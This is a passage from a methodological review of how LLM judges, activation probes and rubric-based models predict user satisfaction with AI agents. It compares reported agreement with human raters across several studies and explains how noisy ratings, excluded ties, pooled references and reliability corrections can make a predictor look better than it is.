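Three of the five researchers work for Evalion, which performed best. Its lead in mean absolute error is too large to be chance, but its lead in correlation is less certain because, with 60 calls, a correlation of 0.755 has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.85. Coval had no satisfaction score of its own, so the researchers wrote a prompt for it, and its result partly reflects that prompt.

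Andrés and colleagues describe Evalion's error as "approaching human-level inter-rater variability", but they don't report how much the ten workers' satisfaction ratings varied. Under the noise model, Evalion would match a typical worker if the workers' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.61, and would do better than one if the correlation were lower. Evalion's errors are also hard to judge without a simple baseline, because most ratings were 4 or 5 and a program that always answered 4 might have had a small error too. The researchers picked calls in which the AI caller had followed its script well, so the sample probably has fewer confused or rambling calls than a real support line gets.

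### When the simulated user gives a rating

The simulated customers in those two studies had no opinions of their own to compare with the annotators' ratings. In *PersonaCUABench*, the simulated user also rates the result, once at delivery and, for tasks that change a website, again after seeing what changed. GPT-5.6-terra plays this user from a profile, such as that of a retired person on a low income, and asks the agent for help as that person would. A separate copy of the same model, acting as an outside judge, scores whether this person would say the agent served them well.

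Two human annotators rated 990 outputs on the same scale. The outputs came from nine agents, each working on 22 tasks with five versions of the request for each task. The table gives each annotator's agreement with the automated ratings.

| Automated rating | Same score, annotators 1 and 2 | Quadratic-weighted kappa, annotators 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, when the agent delivers its work | 37.5%, 37.3% | 0.37, 0.44 |
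| Simulated user, after seeing what changed | 32.1%, 36.4% | 0.33, 0.30 |
| Outside judge, when the agent delivers its work | 48.6%, 58.2% | 0.52, 0.60 |

The annotators agreed more with the outside judge than with the simulated user, but the outside judge's scores predicted task success less well. On tasks such as booking or sending something, the outside judge had a 0.56 chance of scoring a successful attempt above a failed one, where guessing would give 0.50. The chance was 0.62 for the simulated user's first rating and 0.76 for its second. On information-finding tasks, the outside judge's scores correlated at 0.33 with the share of requirements the agent met, compared with 0.59 for the simulated user's.

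The simulated user has an advantage here because it rates the result against the full task, as the automatic check does. The outside judge also has the full task but is instructed to go by what the user said. It may agree more closely with the annotators simply because they rated from the same point of view.

The simulated user is not a reliable stand-in for a real one either. In 138 failed attempts, the agent stopped before the last step because the user had asked for a draft or wanted to check first. The simulated users rated these attempts 3.69 on average at first, but only 1.86 after learning that nothing on the site had changed. A real user who asked for a draft is unlikely to be upset that the agent hadn't sent it. The ratings can also be inconsistent. When two agents attempted the same hiring task, both stopped before sending the offer, as the simulated user wanted, but that user gave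 one a 5 and the other a 2.

The researchers don't report how well the two annotators agreed with each other, although both rated every output. The kappas of 0.52 and 0.60 could therefore match human agreement on this task or be well below it.

### Agreement on empathy and on human-likeness

An LLM judge can agree with human raters on one quality of a reply but not on another. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models as conversation partners for simulated users. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each reply for empathy, fit with the user's persona, and how human it sounded. Five annotators scored 59 turns from ten of these conversations from 1 to 5.

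The first three columns below come from the study. The last is the correlation the noise model predicts between a sixth annotator's ratings and the mean of the first five, treating the kappa between annotators as their correlation.

| Quality | Kappa between annotators | Kappa between judge and annotators | Judge's correlation with the mean | Expected for another annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
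| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fit with the persona | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Human-likeness | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The judge falls short of the human benchmark on all three qualities when measured by kappa. When measured by correlation, it is about as good as another annotator on empathy and clearly worse only on human-likeness. The judge scored every quality higher than the annotators did, by 5 to 9 points on a 100-point scale. This leniency probably explains the difference between the two measures, because it lowers kappa but not correlation. Subtracting a constant from the judge's scores would fix only part of the problem, because its leniency on empathy grew from 0.18 points on the five-point scale in the first turns to 0.50 in later ones.

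The annotators agreed with each other equally well about persona fit and human-likeness, so noisier human ratings can't explain why the judge did much worse on human-likeness.

All these figures may be too high because the annotators could see the judge's scores while rating, which would draw their ratings towards the judge's and each other's. The sample is also very small. On persona fit, the judge's Spearman correlation was only 0.45, so a few extreme turns probably account for much of the 0.74.

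The same judge also gave each conversation a satisfaction score from 1 to 5, but there were no human ratings to check it against. Gong and colleagues instead rescored 46 conversations with a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average satisfaction score was identical in eight of the eleven groups they compared, and they recommend the satisfaction score for comparing results across papers. However, on the harder of their two sets of conversations, 16 of the 17 models averaged about 80 or more out of 100 for satisfaction. Two judges that give nearly every conversation a high score will agree even if neither can identify dissatisfied users. On empathy, where scores had more room to differ, switching judges changed the groups' averages by between −61 and +31 points.

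### Combining nine questions with each rater's habits

The predictors so far ask a language model for a score and take its answer. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, found that this worked poorly on conversations about Microsoft's cloud service. GPT-3.5's direct estimate of satisfaction had a larger error than a program that always guessed the average rating. Their method, LLM-Rubric, treats the model's answers as raw material instead:

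1. The language model answers nine multiple-choice questions about the conversation, each in a separate prompt. One is about overall satisfaction, and the other eight cover qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations. The method records the probability the model gives to every possible answer, not just the most likely one.
2. A small neural network takes this list of probabilities, x, and predicts how a particular human rater, a, would answer each question.
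3. The network first learns from the raters' answers to all nine questions, and then only from their answers about satisfaction.
4. The final prediction is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the network gives a 10% chance to a 2, 60% to a 3 and 30% to a 4, the prediction is 3.2.

The network has two hidden layers and an output for each question i:

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

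z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

predicted probabilities = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)[1; z₂])

Here σ is a nonlinear function, [1; x] is x with a constant 1 prepended, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. All raters share the weights W₁, W₂ and Vᵢ. The weights with a superscript a belong to one rater and capture her habits, such as rarely giving a 4 or caring a lot about citations.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 250 synthetic conversations. Three raters from a pool of 24 scored each conversation, which gave 741 usable sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 4. They then tested the network on 223 conversations that 13 of the same raters had held with an AI assistant, with each rater scoring their own conversations.

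| Method, on the 223 real conversations | Root-mean-square error | Correlation with the user's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average rating | 0.82 | none |
| GPT-3.5's estimate of satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same estimate, adjusted for each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric without the rater's own weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The low error of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with the weak correlation of 0.35. If human ratings have a standard deviation of s, a predictor whose correlation with them is r cannot have a root-mean-square error below s√(1 − r²). On the synthetic conversations, guessing the average gives an error of 0.82, so s is about 0.82. LLM-Rubric's correlation there was 0.40, so its error should be at least 0.75, but the reported error is 0.40.

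Both figures could be right if the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each rater and then averaged the results, though they don't describe doing so. In that case, most of the reduction in error would come from knowing each rater's usual score. Either way, the weak correlation is the better guide for a company that wants to find its least satisfied users.

The study also makes a rough comparison with human raters on the synthetic conversations. The researchers predicted each rater's satisfaction from the answers of other people who had rated the same conversation, instead of from the rater's own answers. These predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the rater's satisfaction rating, slightly below LLM-Rubric's 0.40. However, LLM-Rubric was adjusted to each rater's habits, and these predictions were not. When the researchers adjusted them to the rater's use of the scale,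 the correlation rose to 0.48. Once both methods accounted for the rater, other people's answers therefore predicted satisfaction better than GPT-3.5's did.

GPT-3.5's answers to the eight detailed questions seem to be the main weakness. When the network received users' own answers instead, its correlation with their satisfaction on the real conversations rose to 0.72. A newer model might answer the questions better. The choice of questions also matters, since removing the one about whether the assistant cited sources cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.08. People who ask for technical help may care a lot about citations, but a customer waiting for a refund won't, so a company would need to write its own questions and collect new ratings. It would also need past ratings from each person whose habits it wanted to model.

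### Reading the model's activations

BoRP, from Sun and colleagues, predicts satisfaction from a language model's internal activations, so it also doesn't rely on the model's written score. It learns one standard from experts who share a scoring guide, whereas LLM-Rubric learns individual raters' scoring habits.

BoRP's agreement with the experts was 0.80, well above the 0.57 that one model reached when Sun and colleagues simply asked it for a score. The experts agreed with each other at above 0.90, so their ratings contained little noise. If these figures behave like correlations, a perfect predictor would agree with a single expert at about 0.95, and correcting BoRP's 0.80 for noise raises it only to about 0.84. BoRP would therefore miss nearly 30% of the variation in what the experts agreed on. Noise in the ratings could explain some of the predictors' errors in the other studies, but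 here nearly all of the shortfall comes from the predictor.

### The results side by side

The table lists the main result for each study. Except for Gong and colleagues, the ratings are of satisfaction or something close to it.

| Study | Conversations | Human raters | Scale | Predictor | Humans with each other | Predictor with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krawczyk and colleagues | 104 sales conversations, simulated customers | 3 annotators | 1–5 | Qwen judge | Not reported | 0.78 (Spearman, mean of 3) |
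| Andrés and colleagues | 60 support calls, simulated callers | 10 annotators per call | 1–5 | Three commercial platforms | Not reported | 0.66 to 0.76 (Pearson, median of 10) |
| *PersonaCUABench* | 990 outputs, simulated users | 2 annotators | 1–5 | GPT-5.6-terra as outside judge | Not reported | 0.52 and 0.60 (weighted kappa, one annotator) |
| Gong and colleagues | 59 turns, simulated users | 5 annotators | 1–5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro judge | 0.67 to 0.79 (weighted kappa) | 0.44 to 0.71 (weighted kappa, one annotator) |
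| Hashemi and colleagues, synthetic | 250 conversations, simulated users | 3 of 24 annotators each | 1–4 | LLM-Rubric | 0.36, or 0.48 adjusted for the rater (Pearson, indirect) | 0.40 (Pearson, one annotator) |
| Hashemi and colleagues, real | 223 conversations, real users | The user | 1–4 | LLM-Rubric | Not available, one rating each | 0.35 (Pearson, the user) |
| Sun and colleagues | Chat sessions | Experts with a shared guide | 1–5 | BoRP | Above 0.90 (chance-corrected) | 0.80 (chance-corrected) |

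The figures in the last column aren't comparable across studies, so they don't show that the Orange judge is close to BoRP and far ahead of LLM-Rubric. Leniency affects a kappa but not a correlation, and the mean of several people's ratings is easier to match than one person's. It is safer to compare each predictor with the humans in the same study. Only the rows for Gong, Hashemi and Sun allow this, and in all three the predictor falls short of people on at least one reasonable comparison. Three of the other studies had several people rate the same conversations, so their researchers could calculate the missing human figures from existing data.

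### What the differences between studies suggest

Agreement seems to be higher when the question has an answer that people can check. The annotators in *PersonaCUABench* also recorded whether the agent had met each requirement of a task, and their kappas with GPT-5.6-terra were 0.72 and 0.75. For satisfaction, their kappas with the same model were only 0.52 and 0.60, even though that measure gave partial credit for near misses. LLM-Rubric likewise had a correlation of 0.51 with users on whether the assistant cited sources, compared with 0.35 on satisfaction. But the judge in Gong and colleagues' study did best on empathy, which is hard to check factually.

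Predictions correlate most strongly with satisfaction when the customers are simulated, and least strongly when real users rate their own conversations. Simulated customers' satisfaction may be easier to predict because they explain more of what they want. *PersonaCUABench* cites an experiment that replaced another benchmark's simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were wordier, more polite and more thorough in stating their goals at the start.

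However, the studies with simulated customers also used outside annotators, who rate from the same evidence as the predictor, so the gap may depend more on who rates the conversation than on who takes part in it. In Ferreira and colleagues' study of a cooking assistant, human annotators' ratings also correlated weakly with those of real users, at only 0.24. LLM-Rubric is the only predictor here that was tested on both kinds of conversation, and its correlation fell only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.35. This doesn't show that simulated conversations are a good substitute for real ones, because the correlation was already low and the network had already learned the real users' rating habits.

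The number of raters also accounts for part of the gap. If individual ratings had a reliability of 0.50 in both the sales study and the voice-agent study, the Orange judge's correlation of 0.78 with the mean of three people would correspond to about 0.64 with one person. Evalion's 0.755 with the median of ten, treated as a mean, would correspond to 0.56. This would remove roughly half of Evalion's lead over LLM-Rubric's 0.35 with real users, before adjusting for the easier conversations or the newer language models.

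## How a noisy benchmark makes a predictor look more accurate than it is

Random noise in human ratings lowers every predictor's score, but it lowers the agreement between people even more. A weak predictor can therefore reach the human benchmark just because the ratings are noisy.

Suppose a predictor's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with the true values, so it captures a quarter of the real variation in satisfaction. Under the noise model, researchers would find the following with raters of different reliability:

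| Reliability of one rater | This predictor with one person | Two people with each other | A perfect predictor with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The predictor is the same in every row, and its correlation with the human ratings is always half of what a perfect predictor would get. It falls far short of a person when raters are reliable, appears to match people when the correlation between raters is 0.25, and appears to beat them when it is 0.10. Studies should therefore report the highest correlation a predictor could reach as well as the human benchmark.

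### When people hardly agree at all

One of the classifiers in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates interaction quality, meaning whether the user seemed satisfied. Its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was about 0.14. People's agreement with each other was only 0.13, which a Thoughtful Technologist blog post on the paper's methods calls practically non-existent.

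The classifier agrees with human raters about as well as they agree with each other (a kappa of 0.14 versus 0.13), but this is weak evidence that it is accurate. The test used 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. With a sample that small, a kappa between two raters has a margin of error of more than 0.1 either way, so the data can't show whether the classifier or a person does better. If the two kappas behave like correlations, the classifier's correlation with the true values is about 0.14 / √0.13 = 0.39, which means it accounts for roughly 15% of the variation in those values.

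David Deming, who co-wrote the paper, writes on forklightning that this kind of labelling depends on judgement, since messages vary so much and researchers seldom see everything that surrounds them. The researchers gave the model up to ten earlier messages as a compromise between single messages and whole conversations.

The paper has better evidence for its conclusion that messages asking for information or advice scored higher than requests to produce something. In a passage that National Review quotes, the researchers say they found this difference both in the classifier's scores and in users' own feedback. A very noisy classifier can detect a difference between two large groups of messages if it makes the same errors in both. The kappa can't show whether it does, but the users' feedback separately shows the same difference.

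*WildFeedback* (2024) reports a similar comparison for a GPT model that labelled satisfaction and dissatisfaction in conversations. The table's last column again treats kappa as a correlation, so it is only a rough guide.

| Label | Humans with each other | Model with humans | Model as a share of the human benchmark | Estimated correlation with the true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction quality, Chatterji and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.14 | 108% | 0.39 |
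| Satisfaction, *WildFeedback* | 0.70 | 0.685 | 98% | 0.82 |
| Dissatisfaction, *WildFeedback* | 0.541 | 0.504 | 93% | 0.69 |

The ChatGPT classifier scores highest of the three as a share of the human benchmark, but it is probably the least accurate. Even the *WildFeedback* model, which scores close to humans on a fairly reliable benchmark, found only 48.4% of the dissatisfaction that humans had labelled.

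A reasonable benchmark can also show that a classifier is weak. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 messages to an AI as collaborative or directive and agreed with a kappa of 0.506. The classifier's kappa with their majority label was between 0.199 and 0.395, depending on what the users were working on. The classifier agreed with the majority label much less than the annotators agreed with each other, even though a majority label is easier to match than one person's.

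If raters often disagree, researchers should find out why before using their ratings as a standard. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), the two authors each judged whether the user's task was completed in each of 300 chatbot conversations. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of 0.25. Most of the disagreement came from conversations with no real task, such as a user who says "Hi" and gets a greeting back. One author counted these as completed and the other did not. A rule for such conversations would probably have removed much of the disagreement, but adding annotators who held the same two interpretations would not have.

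Clearer instructions won't always help raters agree. If they still can't agree, their ratings are too poor to validate any predictor, and it is wrong to call a predictor "human-level" because it matches those ratings.

### When people and the predictor face different tests

A fair comparison scores the predictor and a person against the same reference. Cao and Huang, who built an agent that asks about users' expertise, compared individual human ratings with each other but compared the LLM judge with the combined human score. For satisfaction, average agreement (AC2) was 0.72 between individual raters and 0.78 between the judge and the combined score.

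This difference in method could account for the judge's whole lead. If AC2 behaved like a correlation, people who agreed at 0.72 with each other would agree at about 0.78 with the mean of two others and at 0.80 with the mean of three. AC2 doesn't behave exactly like a correlation, so the calculation shows only that the effect is large enough to matter. Cao and Huang describe the judge's agreement as comparable to that between people, which may well be right, but the figures don't support the stronger claim that the judge's agreement is higher.

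Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured the effect directly. Five LLM judges and three people rated 1,182 answers to questions in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations for task quality, which covers whether an answer met requirements that a rater can verify:

| Reference | An LLM judge | A person |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.418 | 0.474 |
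| The mean of two people | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| The mean of all three people | 0.519 | No fair figure, since the person's own rating is in the mean |

The judges are the same in every row, and they do worse than a person in both rows that allow a comparison. But a researcher who scored the judges against the mean of three people's ratings, and people against each other, would get 0.519 for the judges and 0.474 for people and conclude that the judges do better.

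Agreement between humans and agreement between humans and the predictor also need to be measured on the same mix of conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* estimates that its two authors would agree with the LLM's labels on 72% and 81% of conversations. These figures are not directly comparable with the two authors' 62% agreement with each other, because the 62% comes from a sample with equal numbers of conversations that the LLM had labelled as completed, partly completed and not completed. The 72% and 81% are adjusted to the real mix, in which conversations labelled as not completed are rare.

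Such an adjustment can raise measured agreement substantially. Suppose a person agrees with the LLM on 90% of the conversations it labels "completed" and 50% of the rest. Agreement is 63% in a sample with equal numbers of the three labels, but 82% when adjusted to match real conversations, if four-fifths of those are labeled "completed". The researchers would have to adjust human-human agreement in the same way before comparing it with human-LLM agreement.

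With only two human raters, it is also easy to pick the more favourable comparison. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) classified what people used AI for. It reports that the classifier agreed with one of two human reviewers more often than the reviewers agreed with each other, and concludes that the classifier is probably at least as good as a second human coder. But if the classifier were exactly as good as the reviewers, each of the three possible pairs would be equally likely to have the highest agreement, so the classifier would be in the top pair two times out of three. A somewhat worse classifier could often meet this criterion too. Averaging the classifier's agreement with both reviewers removes this advantage. The classifier's kappa of 0.743 with the reviewers' consensus is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the classifier is as good as a second human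 coder, because a consensus is easier to agree with than a single reviewer.

### When researchers leave out the hard cases

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two LLM judges and human annotators chose the more satisfying of two conversations or called a tie. The reported agreement rises as the set of cases shrinks:

| Cases included | Judges with humans | Humans with each other |
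|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 59.0% | 47.4% |
| No ties | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| No ties, and both judges chose the same answer | 83.2% | Not reported |

Agreement is higher in the second row than in the first because ties are left out, not because the judges improved. Gemma 4, one of the two judges, matched 209 of the 350 human ratings, and 208 of 271 without ties. Leaving out ties removed 79 ratings but only one match, because annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings and Gemma 4 did so in 0.6% of pairs. Picking a winner where people see no difference is a real weakness in a judge, and the score without ties doesn't count it.

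The researchers recalculated the human benchmark without ties, and the judges' lead stayed at about 11 points. They didn't report a recalculated benchmark for the last row, where it would probably have risen again, because two judges tend to agree when one conversation is clearly better, and people also find those pairs easier. If the judges were always right on these pairs and each person was right 83.2% of the time, two people would agree on about 72% of them, compared with 65.1% before.

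Agreement between the judges still helps in deciding which verdicts to trust. When the two judges pick different winners, exactly one of them matches any person who also picks a winner, so their average agreement with people is 50%, no better than chance. A company could accept the judges' verdict when they agree and send the other pairs to people. It would then have to report that the 83.2% covers only the 74% of pairs on which the judges agreed.

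The choice of denominator can also make a predictor look more accurate. The study reports that the two annotators agreed with each other and disagreed with a judge in only 7 or 8 of the 175 pairs, fewer than 5%. But this could happen only in the 83 or so pairs where the annotators agreed, and a judge disagreed with them in roughly one in ten of those.

Removing conversations on which people disagree is even riskier, because those may be the bad ones. *Perceived Conversation Quality in Spontaneous Interactions* (2022), a study of conversations between people, found that annotators agreed more about good conversations than about bad ones. When they rated the experience of a whole group, they never agreed well about the bad ones. Following earlier studies, the researchers left out every sample with a weighted kappa below 0.2. This must have removed more bad conversations than good ones. A satisfaction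 predictor tested on data filtered this way could look accurate but still be poor at recognising unhappy customers.

Researchers can leave out cases for good reasons, such as a transcript that is cut off or in a language the annotators don't read. They should choose the rule before seeing the predictor's scores, apply it equally to people and the predictor, and also report the result with no cases left out.

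### When nobody measured human agreement

A study with one annotator per conversation has no human benchmark, however many conversations it includes. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer Lowe's that evaluates about 50,000 chatbot records a day. Four trained annotators labelled 12,980 records to validate the system, but only one annotator labelled each record.

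The system's best model reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over all classes) of 0.93. The large sample makes this figure fairly precise but doesn't show how good it is. The system makes far more mistakes than a person if two annotators would reach 0.98 against each other, but it may be better than a person if they would reach only 0.88. The annotators labelled different records, so the data can't show whether they applied the categories differently. Kumar M and colleagues acknowledge this and say the 0.93 is agreement with the available labels, not with a settled human consensus.

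The 0.93 measures how well the system identifies what a customer wants and which products the conversation concerns, not satisfaction or quality. The system chooses from 14 broad intents, 156 narrower ones and two sets of product categories. Recognizing a refund request, for example, is much easier than judging how the customer felt about the answer. The system also scores helpfulness, truthfulness and clarity, but the paper doesn't report how well these scores agree with human ratings. A reader could easily assume that the 0.93 covers them too.

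To address this gap, the researchers could have had a second annotator label 300 of the records. This would have added only about 2% more labels and let them estimate human agreement on the common categories and on the quality scores to within about 0.1. They would have needed more double-labelled records for the rarest of the 156 intents.

### When a correction goes too far

Dividing a predictor's correlation with human ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability corrects for noise in the ratings. If the reliability estimate is too low, the correction is too large and makes the predictor look more accurate than it is.

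Suppose a predictor has a correlation of 0.40 with the ratings of single annotators:

| Estimated reliability | Corrected correlation | Share of true variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 / √0.45 = 0.60 | 36% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 / √0.30 = 0.73 | 53% |
| 0.15 | 0.40 / √0.15 = 1.03 | More than 100% |

The last row is impossible, since no correlation can exceed 1. Small studies can easily produce such results. If two annotators rate the same 100 conversations and their ratings have a correlation of 0.30, the 95% interval for the reliability runs from about 0.11 to 0.47. All three rows are compatible with those data, so researchers can't tell from the study whether a predictor is mediocre or excellent. The correlation of 0.40 is uncertain too, with an interval from about 0.22 to 0.55, and the correction enlarges both the estimate and its uncertainty.

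A corrected value above 1 is a sign that something is wrong. The sample may be too small, or the predictor may share some of the annotators' errors, which the noise model assumes does not happen. Reporting the value as 1 would hide the problem, and an equally bad estimate that comes out at 0.90 would show no sign of it.

Researchers can also use the wrong kind of reliability. If the 0.40 is a correlation with the mean of three annotators, the correction needs the reliability of that mean. With a single-rater reliability of 0.30, the mean's reliability is 0.56 and the corrected correlation is 0.53. Using 0.30 by mistake gives 0.73. Using Krippendorff's alpha can also inflate the corrected correlation when annotators all rate the same conversations but differ in strictness. Alpha was close to zero in *Too Late to Prune*, and dividing by its square root would make almost any predictor look perfect.

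The remedy is to collect more data and report a range instead of a single figure. With 1,000 conversations, each rated by two annotators, the interval for the reliability narrows to between 0.24 and 0.36, which puts the corrected correlation between 0.67 and 0.81. This range ignores the uncertainty in the observed correlation of 0.40. To include it, researchers can resample the conversations many times and repeat the whole calculation each time, including the estimate of reliability.

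### Why agreement among LLM judges is no substitute

LLM judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, since most of them learned from similar text and went through similar training. Agreement among several judges is therefore not enough to show that they are right, even when human ratings are expensive and noisy.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured agreement between individual human raters, between individual judges, and between individual judges and humans, all on the same answers. The raters scored task quality, whether the language was acceptable, and whether the answer contained hallucinations (made-up claims). The last column shows the judge-human correlation divided by the square root of the product of the human-human and judge-judge correlations. This removes random noise from both sides and estimates how closely the judges' shared view matches the humans' shared view.

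| Quality | Judges with each other | People with each other | Judges with people | Shared views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

On language and hallucinations, the judges agreed with each other almost exactly as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. Their agreement with each other alone would make them look as good as a human panel. The judges came much closer to people on task quality, the only question with a verifiable answer. Satisfaction has no verifiable answer, so it is probably more like language and hallucinations, though the study didn't test it.

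Adding judges helps only up to a point. The average of all five judges correlated at about 0.63 with the mean of two people's ratings of task quality, higher than a third person's 0.55. But its correlation was lower than a person's on language (0.38 against 0.43) and hallucinations (0.41 against 0.44).

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would match a person on these last two. Their data don't support a claim that strong. They assume that each extra judge adds about 0.6 times as much as the one before, but the benefit of averaging normally fades more slowly. By the usual formula for averages, eight to ten similar judges would match one person on hallucinations. Their broader point still holds, because the average of even an unlimited number of judges would have a correlation of only about 0.49 with the mean rating of two people, while a perfect predictor would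 reach 0.73.

The same study has a more striking result on health advice, where judges and people picked the better of two answers. The judges' kappa was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. But the human labels were pooled from 15 annotators with no record of who gave which label, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed with each other. Noise in their labels may explain some of the gap between the two kappas.

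A single agreement figure for people and LLMs together can hide how well the LLMs agree with the people. *How Do I ...?* (2026) had 11 LLMs and three human experts classify questions that students had asked a chatbot. On the questions that people labelled, the average kappa was 0.532 among the LLMs, 0.472 among the humans, and 0.517 among all 14 raters. Those 14 raters form 91 pairs, of which 55 are two LLMs and only 33 are an LLM and a person. The combined figure could therefore be respectable even if the LLMs agreed poorly with people.

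If all three figures cover the same questions, the average kappa between an LLM and a person was roughly 0.50, slightly higher than between two people. The researchers conclude that the labels the LLMs agreed on diverged from the human labels, but these averages are weak evidence of that.

A company that uses several judges should report how often they agree with each other separately from how often they agree with people. It can save money by having people rate mainly the conversations on which the judges disagree, but it should add a random sample of those on which they agree, because any errors the judges share will be there.

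### When more than one answer is defensible

The noise model treats disagreement as error around one true value, but sometimes there is no single right answer. For example, "Ok, thanks" after a promised refund could reasonably count as satisfied or dissatisfied, and an annotator who has to choose may pick either.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that forcing a choice can lead researchers to select the wrong judge. They distinguish a forced choice from a response set, which is every answer the rater considers reasonable. Their model of how people arrive at a forced choice is

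O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the share of people who, on careful reflection, would accept each possible set of answers. E gives the probabilities that a lapse of attention changes a person's set, and F gives the probabilities that the person picks each answer from the resulting set. O is the resulting split of single answers, which is what researchers normally see.

Forcing people to choose one answer loses information even when there are no lapses. Suppose 50% of people would accept only "satisfied" for a conversation, 10% only "dissatisfied", and 40% either. If those who accept either choose "satisfied" three times out of four, the forced answers split 80% to 20%. Only 20% choose "dissatisfied", although half of all people consider that answer reasonable. The split would be the same if nobody accepted both answers and 20% accepted only "dissatisfied". Forced choices alone can't distinguish these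 two situations, no matter how many people take part.

Ambiguous conversations affect the choice of judge when people and judges resolve them differently. Suppose there are 100 conversations. The customer is clearly satisfied in 40 and clearly dissatisfied in 20, and either answer is defensible in the other 40. When people have to choose, they call the ambiguous ones "satisfied". Judge X gets every clear case right and calls the ambiguous ones "dissatisfied". Judge Y calls the ambiguous ones "satisfied", as people do, but also labels half of the clearly dissatisfied customers "satisfied".

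| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the forced human answer | 60% | 90% |
| Gives an answer that people consider defensible | 100% | 90% |
| Clearly dissatisfied customers found, out of 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Possibly or clearly dissatisfied customers found, out of 60 | 60 | 10 |

Y would beat X by a wide margin in the usual validation, but it is the wrong choice for a company that wants to follow up with every customer who might be unhappy. Y may suit a company that wants to contact only the clear cases, since 40 of X's 60 alerts would be for ambiguous ones. Guerdan and colleagues leave this decision to the judge's user, who has to set how many people must accept an answer before it counts.

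Guerdan and colleagues then tested five commercial LLMs as judges of toxic language, using a dataset of online comments. Standard validation selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for ambiguity. The size of this effect is less certain than its existence, because such datasets normally record only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how people choose between answers they find equally reasonable. They also assumed that everyone chooses in the same way and is equally prone to lapses. The study covered toxicity, so the figure could be quite different for satisfaction.

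A company can avoid most of these assumptions by asking annotators to mark every answer they would accept, known as a response set. When there are only two answers, a "could be either" option collects the same information, provided the instructions tell annotators to use it whenever both seem reasonable. If the company already has thousands of forced choices, it could collect response sets for a few hundred of the same conversations and see which answer people tend to give when they would accept both. The judge should get the same options, because otherwise it will also have to pick one answer in ambiguous cases.

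## Using predicted satisfaction to choose between agents

A company with two candidate agents can try both on real or simulated customers and keep the one with the higher average predicted satisfaction. This can work even if the predictor is too noisy to trust on any single conversation, because random errors largely cancel out over many conversations. However, the averages will still be skewed if the predictor tends to favour one agent's style.

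### What averaging removes

Suppose a predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale, which makes it a poor guide to any one conversation. The company scores 800 conversations with each agent. If the errors are independent, they give the difference between the two averages a standard error of

√(1²/800 + 1²/800) = 0.05 points

A true difference of 0.2 points would be four standard errors, which is easy to detect. But suppose the predictor overrates long, apologetic replies and agent A writes more of them, so its average score is 0.1 points too high relative to agent B's. A larger sample would not remove this error, and would make the company more confident in the biased result. The table shows how often two equally good agents would appear significantly different, counting only the predictor's errors.

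| Conversations per agent | Standard error of the difference | False difference, no bias | False difference, 0.1-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.158 | 5% | 10% |
| 800 | 0.050 | 5% | 52% |
| 8,000 | 0.016 | 5% | Nearly 100% |

Satisfaction also varies between customers, which adds noise. If the standard deviation of that variation is also 1 point, the standard error with 800 conversations rises from 0.05 to 0.07.

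Both agents also need the same mix of customers. In *GAUGE*, agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical simulated customers, but predicted satisfaction for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. If the less satisfied group made up 10 percentage points more of one agent's customers, that agent's average would be 0.12 points lower for that reason alone. Assigning customers to agents at random prevents this.

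Averaging real users' ratings by agent can greatly increase the correlation between them. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, had people hold 776 ten-minute conversations with seven voice agents and rate each one on several qualities. Ratings of how natural the agent sounded and how well it did the task had a correlation of 0.53 across single conversations and 0.95 across the seven agents' averages. However, with only seven agents of very different quality, almost any two ratings will rank them similarly.

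### Correcting the average with human ratings

A company can measure the predictor's bias by collecting human ratings for some of the conversations. It then adds the average gap between the human and predicted scores to the average prediction:

corrected average = average prediction + average of (human rating − prediction) on the rated conversations

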